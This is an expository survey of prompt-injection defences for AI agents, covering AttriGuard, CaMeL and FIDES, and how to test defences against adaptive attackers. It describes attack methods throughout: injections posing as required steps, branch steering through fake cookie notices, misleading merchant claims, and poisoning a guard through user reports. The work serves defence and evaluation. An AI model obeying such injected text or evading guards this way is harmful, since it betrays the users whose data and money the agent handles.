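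### Checks that need no secret

Later defences still test what caused an action but don't depend on hiding the test. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's comparison. Its second run keeps the user's request and rewrites the retrieved data to remove anything that works as a command, while preserving the facts. An action that the user's request supports should still occur in the second run, so AttriGuard blocks any tool call that doesn't occur there.

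AttriGuard makes it harder than MELON does for an attacker to benefit from an injection that behaves differently in the two runs. An injection that does nothing in the second run escapes detection in MELON, but AttriGuard blocks its tool call, so the attacker has to make the call happen in both runs.

He and colleagues tested this on 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 as the agent. Their attacker received a description of each defence and could see which tool calls it had blocked. PromptArmor, one of the defences they compared, uses a general language model to find and delete injected instructions. The table gives attack success rates.

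| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive, 200 queries | Adaptive, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

MELON looked as good as any other defence against the fixed attack but did worst once the attacker adapted. This agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found on a different model.

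AttriGuard's 6.6% is four successful attacks out of 61, and on Llama-3.3-70B six succeeded. All of them had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. The attacker removed every command and left only a hint that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as a useful step towards the user's task. AttriGuard can't easily stop an attack whose goal overlaps with what the user wanted. It also doesn't cover user requests to follow instructions in outside text, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

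AttriGuard's designers also designed the attack on it, so others may find a stronger one. In tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, fixed attacks on AttriGuard succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and 8.1% with Llama-3.3-70B, whereas He and colleagues had reported zero.

*CausalArmor* (2026) measures influence more directly. It removes one passage of untrusted text at a time and checks how much the agent's probability of taking an action changes. If an untrusted passage influences the action more than the user's request does, CausalArmor turns on further defences. To avoid triggering them, even an attacker who knows exactly how this works has to reduce the influence of the text the attack depends on.

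### Secrecy as a delay

The case for secrecy is that it makes attacks take more time and computation. Jain and colleagues argue that computational demands matter more for language models than for image classifiers, because a GCG attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on images. A defence that greatly increases the computation required is therefore worth having, even if an attacker with unlimited resources could beat it. Jain and colleagues focus on grey-box attackers because some deployed systems, such as ChatGPT, already depend on hidden parameters.

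Like a key, a model's billions of hidden parameters are impossible to guess, but a company can't replace a leaked model as easily as a leaked key. An attacker may not need the parameters anyway. Jain and colleagues themselves point out that attackers can build adversarial suffixes on open models and then use them successfully on ChatGPT.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, provided that amount is beyond current technology, as it is for guessing a 128-bit key. They would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

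The MELON results give a rough idea of how much hiding a defence's design helps. Attack success rose from 76% to 95% when attackers knew the design, so secrecy protected about a fifth of the cases, and would do so only until someone published or guessed how MELON works.

Fresh randomness protects better when the attacker has to predict it. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a defence against attackers who use machine learning to extract information from a chip's power consumption. The defence distorted the power signal by a fixed, public rule. Retraining on distorted signals raised the attacker's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5% for one of the models tested. The paper calls such a rule obfuscation and suggests drawing a new secret pattern for every run, so the attacker would have no fixed distortion to learn. That should help, although attackers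 can sometimes average over random draws, as expectation over transformation does against image purifiers.

The value of a delay depends on how the defender uses the time. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the delay caused by a detector that screens web pages for an AI agent. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original injections, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded on 84% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 94% without it. The detector raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0. Those seven extra attempts could be enough for an operator who investigates after the first few blocked pages, but they help much less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent, where the operator never sees the failures.

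## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

MELON and AttriGuard are designed to detect whether outside text caused an agent's action. Other defences are designed to prevent outside text from acting as an instruction.

Prompt injection is possible because a model takes instructions and data through one channel. In an agent, that channel is a list of messages that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every tool call with its result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that the software joins this list into a single string and gives it to the model before every step. The agent's next action can therefore depend on an attacker's text as well as the user's request, because nothing in the model forces it to take instructions only from the user.

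Designers can prompt or train the model to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data, or they can write code outside the model that prevents untrusted data from reaching the component that chooses actions.

### Asking or training the model

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are two methods that change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. For example, the system might put a special symbol around each retrieved email and tell the model not to follow instructions inside the symbols. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads the real task last.

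StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model itself. StruQ uses delimiters to put instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt, and trains the model to obey only the instruction part. Meta SecAlign trains on pairs of answers. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes how its designers build each pair. They take an ordinary request with its data and insert a second request at a random place in the data, which gives a prompt x. The original model then answers the two requests separately. Its answer to the user's request, y₁, is the one to prefer, and its answer to the inserted request, y₂, is the one to avoid. Training minimises a standard loss called direct preference optimisation:

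L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ the original model, β a constant and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as y₁ becomes more likely than it was under the original model and y₂ less likely. The finished model takes no extra computation to run.

Nasr and colleagues re-tested all four defences in 2025. The table gives attack success rates for the three they tested on AgentDojo.

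| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | about 1% | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Participants in a red-teaming competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. (The organizers describe Spotlighting as marking the trusted text, though it is usually described as marking the untrusted text.) One common injection presents the attacker's task as a step the agent must finish before it can do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request, as sandwiching does, doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

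In the StruQ test, the attacker had a simpler goal, to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The attack succeeded in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, often with text that imitated the developer's instructions. They compare StruQ and Meta SecAlign to early adversarial training for image classifiers, which used attacks prepared in advance and failed against new ones. The versions that worked searched for new attacks throughout training.

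A low success rate for fixed attacks may not be due to the defence. In *AutoDojo*, a fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. On GPT-4o-mini, where fixed attacks work, Spotlighting made little difference. On three groups of tasks, the attack succeeded 42%, 28% and 72% of the time with Spotlighting, and 41%, 29% and 80% without it.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed an adaptive attack for each of eight other agent defences and bypassed them all, with success rates consistently above 50%.

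### CaMeL's fixed plan

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on this "dual LLM" pattern and enforces the split in code. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point it has seen no emails, web pages or tool results.
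2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the planning model never reads.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance examines the tool, its inputs and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

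Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a 3pm meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in the team's chat channel. The program's three lines read the channel, use the quarantined model to find Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the user's files. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and no line of the program forwards files.

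The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The plan would run as written and send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL can stop this because it records that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will refuse the call. However, the same policy would refuse Bob's real address, which came from the same channel. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has a similar example, in which an injection cannot change an email's subject or body but the recipient's address remains untrusted. To keep sending such messages under this policy, an operator has to get the address from a safer source, such as the user or a contact list that outsiders can't edit.

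CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the whole program before it starts. It maps every path the program could take and looks for paths that break a rule, for example by sending money to a recipient taken from untrusted text. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program.

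### FIDES and its labels

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft based FIDES on information-flow control, a computer security method that labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. FIDES's planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both. In general, a value z made from x and y gets the label

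ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that respects both originals.

The planner's conversation also has a label, which starts as trusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted. Suppose the user asks FIDES to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to their manager, but one email contains an instruction to send the newest message to a stranger.

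1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES marks the emails as untrusted, stores them in a variable and gives the planner its name.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. This model reads the attacker's instruction, but it has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also marked untrusted.
3. The planner proposes sending the second variable to the manager.
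4. The policy checks that the planner made this decision in a trusted conversation and that the recipient came from trusted text. Both are true, so FIDES sends the message.

The policy allows untrusted data in the body of a message, because otherwise the agent could never send a summary of an email. An attacker can therefore make the summary false or empty, but can't change its recipient or add a second message.

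For other tasks, the planner needs some information about the content. For example, a user may want a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request. The planner can read only a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. The attacker can influence this answer, but it has only two possible values, so a designer can check every member of the reachable set. The planner can also read a variable in full, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions from that point on.

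### Results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policy checks turned off and to zero with them on. Without the checks, hiding text in variables did not stop every injection, because the planner could still open the variables.

The zero needs qualification. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will write to. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and ruled them out.

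The next table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four groups, an unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks, an ordinary agent with the same checks as FIDES completes 42%, and FIDES completes 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise the 8-point gain over the ordinary agent with checks, but FIDES still completes about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some of that loss comes from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

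Most of the failures that Costa and colleagues examined were intended. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the planner must see a tool's output before choosing its next action, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. One banking task, for instance, is to read a landlord's notice and do what it says, so an agent that obeyed the notice would also obey an attacker who had edited it.

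CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *AutoDojo* found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary performance on four of five models. The injections in *AutoDojo* were adaptive, but rewording an injection can't change a plan that CaMeL's planner wrote before reading it.

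CaMeL's performance also depends on how well its operator documents the tools. The planner writes code to process each tool's output before receiving any output, so it needs a description of the format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, they found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This drop seems to be shrinking as planners improve.

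### What an attacker can do within the plan

Attacker-controlled data cannot influence CaMeL's program, because the planner never receives that data. An attacker who controls an email still indirectly influences the values that pass through the program, such as a summary of the email, any address extracted from it, and any yes-or-no answer about it.

A quarantined model's answers can decide what the agent does next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything it expects might appear, such as a cookie banner. A quarantined vision model then reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and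 four branches on AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The vision model identified this as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to a site the attacker controlled. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions the planner had already approved. Policies are hard to apply here because a click at certain coordinates could do almost anything, whereas an email has a recipient that a policy can check. Foerster and colleagues tested two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer, and found attacks that got past both.

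*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) moves the check to the agent's web requests and tool calls, where the meaning of an action is clearer. Its defence, COBRA, sets limits in advance on what each branch may do, then compares the requests and calls with those limits. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from published benchmarks. This result is promising, but the defence still needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it.

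Private data can also leak through an approved action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plan in which a quarantined model writes a reply to an email while it has access to the user's private notes. Without labels, an injection can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. CaMeL's labels block the reply, but if the attacker can see the refused request and its contents, the notes still leak. Showing only the name of the refused tool prevents this.

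### Signing a purchase

AP2 is Google's protocol for letting agents shop and pay on people's behalf. Each purchase has three digitally signed records covering what the user wanted, what is in the cart, and how the user will pay. The signatures prove that nobody altered the transaction after it was signed. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows that the signatures don't protect the agent's choice of what to put in the cart. The agent reads merchants' product descriptions before choosing, so a dishonest merchant can use them to influence the choice.

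Louck and colleagues tested three attacks on the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. In the first, the merchant's text got the agent to look up another customer's payment details 90% of the time. The second succeeded 56% of the time in getting the agent to build a cart that didn't match what the user had been shown. The third contained no instructions, only a single claim about stock or about how one product is related to another. In 73.3% of cases, it led the agent to buy a more expensive item than it would otherwise have chosen. This attack also worked on all seventeen Google models they tested, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company.

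Training a model to ignore injected instructions does not address the third attack, because that attack contains no instructions. Isolating the planner would not necessarily stop it either. If a plan uses a quarantined model to choose which shoe to buy, the choice still depends on the merchant's description. A plan that compares the listed prices in ordinary code would be unaffected by the claim, but many purchases involve more than price.

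Their proposed defence, A-VIP, removes the customer's identifier from the agent's control, so the agent can't request anyone else's payment details. It also compares each item in the cart with the listing the user saw, but does not try to judge the merchant's text. These measures blocked the first two attacks without any false alarms. After the third attack, the cart matches the listing and every record is consistent, so A-VIP can only check the purchase against the user's budget or, if the user hasn't set one, ask them to confirm spending they had not authorised.

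AP2 already allows limits on the price and on who receives the money. But one of its two sample shopping agents, the one for purchases that a user confirms in person, leaves the list of limits empty, so the policy check never finds a violation and offers no protection.

### Text that the system wrongly trusts

FIDES assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If either contains an attacker's text, the planner reads it directly, and the guarantee no longer applies.

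Peters-Gill and colleagues found this problem in systems where several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asks the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send the summary. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database, which the first two agents correctly handle as data. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then adds a step to its plan and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

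Each agent had kept untrusted data out of its own planner, but the system as a whole had not. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen for some request in any such system that has at least one tool returning untrusted data and at least two agents that can pass tool results to one another. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on five models, attack success averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. The 0.2% came from attacks that were not designed for this weakness, so it probably understates the risk.

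A user who pastes a suspicious email into a request creates the same problem, because the planner can't distinguish the email's text from the user's own words. The interface could offer a separate box for pasted material and label its contents as untrusted, but this works only if users paste into it.

Tool descriptions are riskier when operators connect agents to tools published by strangers. The planner uses these descriptions to write its plan, so a malicious one can change the plan. Louck and colleagues point to studies of poisoned descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. An operator can review the descriptions and freeze their wording before deployment, so that attackers cannot change them until the next update.

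Text can lose the label that marks it as untrusted when an agent stores it in memory. Suppose an agent saves a summary of an untrusted email, and a later session loads it as background about the user. Unless the system saved the label too, the planner will treat the attacker's words as trusted. Louck and colleagues cite a design that ties every memory to its source, so an attacker can't later forge its origin.

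Labels can also be wrong because somebody chose to relax them. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector clears it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee too much this way. An attacker who can fool the detector could then write directly to the planner. Adaptive attacks got past every detector that Nasr and colleagues tried, so relabeling documents this way would remove much of the protection that labels provide.

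### The cost in lost functions

Isolation also takes more computation. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt. In the computer-use tests, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

The greater drawback of isolation is that the agent can do less. Foerster and colleagues report that isolation kept up to 57% of the performance of a strong computer-use agent. That figure counts a task as a success if any of five attempts works. With one attempt, it was 28%.

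Some of those functions are hard to separate from the vulnerability. *AutoDojo* sorts user requests by how much they leave to outside text. It tested a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence. The attack succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to find details such as an amount or a recipient, and 87.5% when the user told the agent to follow a document's instructions. A planner that never reads the document can't carry out that last kind of request, so an operator who wants to support it has to accept the risk or involve a person.

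Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to isolation, because benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely, whereas agents in real use often ask for approval before any consequential action. A system with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with existing designs, and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody was available to approve actions.

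Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This restores the lost function and takes little time, but it makes the user responsible for spotting injections, because Prudentia will treat any that the user misses as trusted instructions.

Adaptive attacks overcame prompting and training so easily that neither is reliable enough for an agent that can spend money or send private data. Isolation works well for jobs that a user can specify in advance, such as sending a report to a named person, because the planner has little need to read the data. It works much less well for an assistant that goes through an inbox, where a safer design might let the agent read and draft freely but require approval for each message it sends.

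## How to test whether a component is out of the attacker's reach

Anyone who reads CaMeL's code can confirm that its planner never receives a tool's output. Paraphrasers, guard models and most other components offer nothing so easy to confirm, so their designers have to test them. A sound test has four steps:

1. Draw the data flow, with an arrow for every route by which text, scores or error messages can travel. Include what the attacker gets back and any logs that feed later training.
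2. For each component, go through the four kinds of influence: supplying its input, reaching it through another component, knowing how it works, and shaping the data it learned from. Write down which ones the attacker lacks, and what stops them.
3. Replace the component's output with the worst value it could take, and see whether the pipeline is still safe.
4. Attack the whole pipeline end to end, with an attack designed for it.

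Carlini and colleagues ask every designer to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because a security claim without such a threat model is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. The first two steps do this for each component separately, since a statement about the whole system can easily miss an attack through an intermediate component.

Progent, a defence for AI agents, restricts an agent to a list of permitted tool calls, but a language model can widen the list after reading what the tools return. An attacker who can write to a tool's output can therefore indirectly influence the agent's permissions. Progent's designers tested attacks on this mechanism and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attacks it again with injections that present the malicious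 call as a necessary, already authorised step.

The third step, in which the evaluator sets the rewriter's output by hand, can save a lot of work. The evaluator can choose any output, while an attacker can only get the rewriter to produce outputs in its reachable set R. If the pipeline withstands whatever the evaluator chooses, there is no need to work out what R contains. If it fails, the result is inconclusive because the attacker may be unable to produce that output, and the fourth step has to determine whether they can.

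Replacing a component's outputs also shows which components to attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that complex defences often have only one or two parts that matter, and that attacks on those parts were simpler and stronger.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a homework helper for teenagers. A paraphraser rewords each prompt, the main model answers the reworded version, and an output guard reads only the answer and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Users can press a button to report a wrongly blocked answer, and each month the company retrains the guard on those reports. The designer says attackers can't influence the guard because it never sees anything they type.

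| Component | Attacker supplies its input | Attacker reaches it through another component | Attacker knows how it works | Attacker shapes its training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | Yes | No | Yes, it is a public model | Unlikely |
| Main model | No | Yes, through the paraphraser | Partly | Possibly, through web pages |
| Output guard | No | Yes, through the answer | Partly, from what it blocks | Yes, through the report button |

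The designer is right about the first column of the guard's row, but the other three are open to the attacker. The button is the most serious gap, because an attacker could report harmful answers as harmless until the guard learns to pass them. Even a skilful attack on the current guard would not have revealed this. The company could assign a person to check every report, or retrain the guard only on examples that its own staff wrote.

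Next, the evaluator replaces outputs. The guard's worst output is "pass". The paraphraser's worst output is whatever text most reliably breaks the main model, so the evaluator writes to the main model directly. Suppose the evaluator tries 200 harmful requests on each version of the pipeline, adapts the attack each time, and gets these invented results:

| Paraphraser | Output guard | Harmful answers delivered |
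|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 58 of 200 (29%) |
| Replaced by the evaluator's text | Working | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| Working | Always passes | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Replaced by the evaluator's text | Always passes | 184 of 200 (92%) |

Removing the paraphraser raises attack success by only three percentage points as long as the guard is working, while removing the guard raises it from 29% to 75%. Further testing should therefore concentrate on the guard, and the company might drop the paraphraser if it garbles many ordinary questions. A static test with old GCG suffixes could have made the paraphraser seem more important than the guard, because the paraphraser stops most of those suffixes and leaves the guard almost nothing to catch.

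The evaluator can also use the table to check whether the attack was strong enough. An evaluator who writes directly to the main model can write anything the paraphraser would have produced, so the strongest attack on the second version must do at least as well as the strongest attack on the first. A clearly lower result in the second row would have meant that the attack was too weak.

### What zero successes show

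Suppose the company improves the guard, and the evaluator then makes 50 attempts without a single success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If an evaluator makes about 50 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is close to 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

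The bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those 50, so a new attack might exceed it. For example, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set 16 AI agents to search for prompt injections together. The agents shared notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make a target model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request.

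When the target was Gemini 4 Argon, three weaker Gemini models acting as the attacker failed in all 100 scenarios, with 150 queries for each. The formula gives an upper bound of 3%. Gemini 4 Argon then attacked a copy of itself and succeeded in 13 scenarios with 150 queries, and in 34 with the full budget of 320. (In a separate run, one of the weaker attackers did succeed about 1% of the time.)

The formula also assumes independent attempts. Fifty rewordings of one trick may all fail for the same reason, and then they count for little more than a single attempt. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how this can mislead people who count attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B, over 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the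 tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. This gap could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. They attribute it to the tools reusing a trick once they find one that works. Both tools check for variety by measuring differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's designers had reported that it could pass this check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A report on a red-teaming exercise should therefore count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks.

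### What to report

An attack's success rate against a defended system means little without its success rate against the same system undefended. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the standard static attack on the AgentDojo tasks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Any of the seven defences they paired with that model would therefore have scored perfectly on a static test. Their adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 71% with MELON and 49% with PIGuard, so MELON gave the model almost no extra protection.

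The test of Progent had three parts: a standard attack without the defence, the same attack with it, and an adaptive attack with it. That is better than most designs, but it lacks an adaptive attack on the undefended agent. Without that comparison, a low success rate for the adaptive attack could mean that Progent works or that the agent was too weak to carry out the attacker's task.

Testers should also report attack success as a curve over the number of attempts rather than as a single number. The table gives attack success rates from Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, which were run with safeguards outside the target models turned off.

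| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash look fairly resistant to the weaker attacker, but both fail almost every time against the stronger attacker with the larger budget.

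The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) also measured the effect of more attempts. In its 21 scenarios, a language model attacks a second model, reads each reply and changes its approach, while the defending model has no memory of earlier attempts. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Repetition alone may explain some of this increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. An evaluator can separate the effect of repetition from that of adaptation by also running an attacker that never sees the replies, as Bayoumi and colleagues did.

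Overall attack success rates in that benchmark can obscure large differences between scenarios. The rates were similar for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), yet in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Each of those scenario rates is based on only 15 contests, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4. Testing with only one attacking model can also miss many attacks, since three models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone.

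The report should then say what the attacker could see and change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) states clearly that its attacker can alter a pop-up and the appearance of pages under their control, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence. The attacker gets up to ten rounds, with feedback after each, and refines the attack separately for every defence. Ten rounds is a small budget, since Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 110 queries for its first success against MELON on GPT-5 Mini.

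Small differences in what the attacker can see may matter. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the private reasoning of its target, Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker's success rate rose from zero to 8%.

A comparison between defences is fair only if each one faces an attack tailored to it. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for agents, gives its attacker a description of the system and up to 200 runs per task. It tests rival defences with attacks not tailored to them, and acknowledges that this may understate how vulnerable they are.

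Security results should be reported with the harm to ordinary use, because a system can block every attack by refusing every request. Without an attack, GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of AgentDojo tasks with no defense, 54% with PIGuard and 42% with Protect AI's detector. For a component that rejects inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the share of attacks it catches against the share of ordinary inputs it rejects, at every threshold, which lets readers compare two detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

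### The judge is also a component

Testers have to decide whether each attack worked. For image classifiers they compare two labels, but for language models they often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge processes text that the attacker has influenced, so it needs the same scrutiny as a guard.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three ways judges fail. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the target, so a real success looks like a failure. Finally, a defence may contain a filter that resembles the judge, or the judge itself.

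The homework helper shows how badly the third failure can distort a result. Suppose the guard wrongly passes 20 harmful answers out of 200. If the evaluator also uses the guard model as the judge, the judge will pass the same 20 answers, and the measured attack success rate will be zero. An unrelated judge that misses 15% of harmful answers would still flag about 17 of the 20.

An automated attacker can exploit a scoring rule without anybody intending it. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked the StruQ defence, aiming to make the model output a chosen phrase. The attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, but the higher score was not evidence about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand, and in the part of the study with human attackers, people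 reviewed disputed verdicts.

High success rates should be checked as carefully as low ones. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports 100% success on twelve models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attacks clearly worked very well, but the exact figure depends on whether GPT-4 accepted some answers that a specialist would call useless.

Where possible, ordinary code should determine whether an attack succeeded. *Adaptive Adversaries* uses code to check whether the defending model released forbidden information or took a forbidden action. Kurakin and colleagues' code compares the tool call with the one the attacker wanted. Even code can have gaps, though. Theirs compares text by counting letters and ignores their order, so "listen" would match "silent", although this is unlikely to have affected many results.

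### Why designers' own attacks fall short

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance in 2019, after a series of defences had failed soon after publication. They advise designers who have finished building a defence to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to break it. They provide a long checklist but warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass them all and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

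By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences, all from leading conferences, and circumvented every one without new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence but had not worked out how to adapt it to their own.

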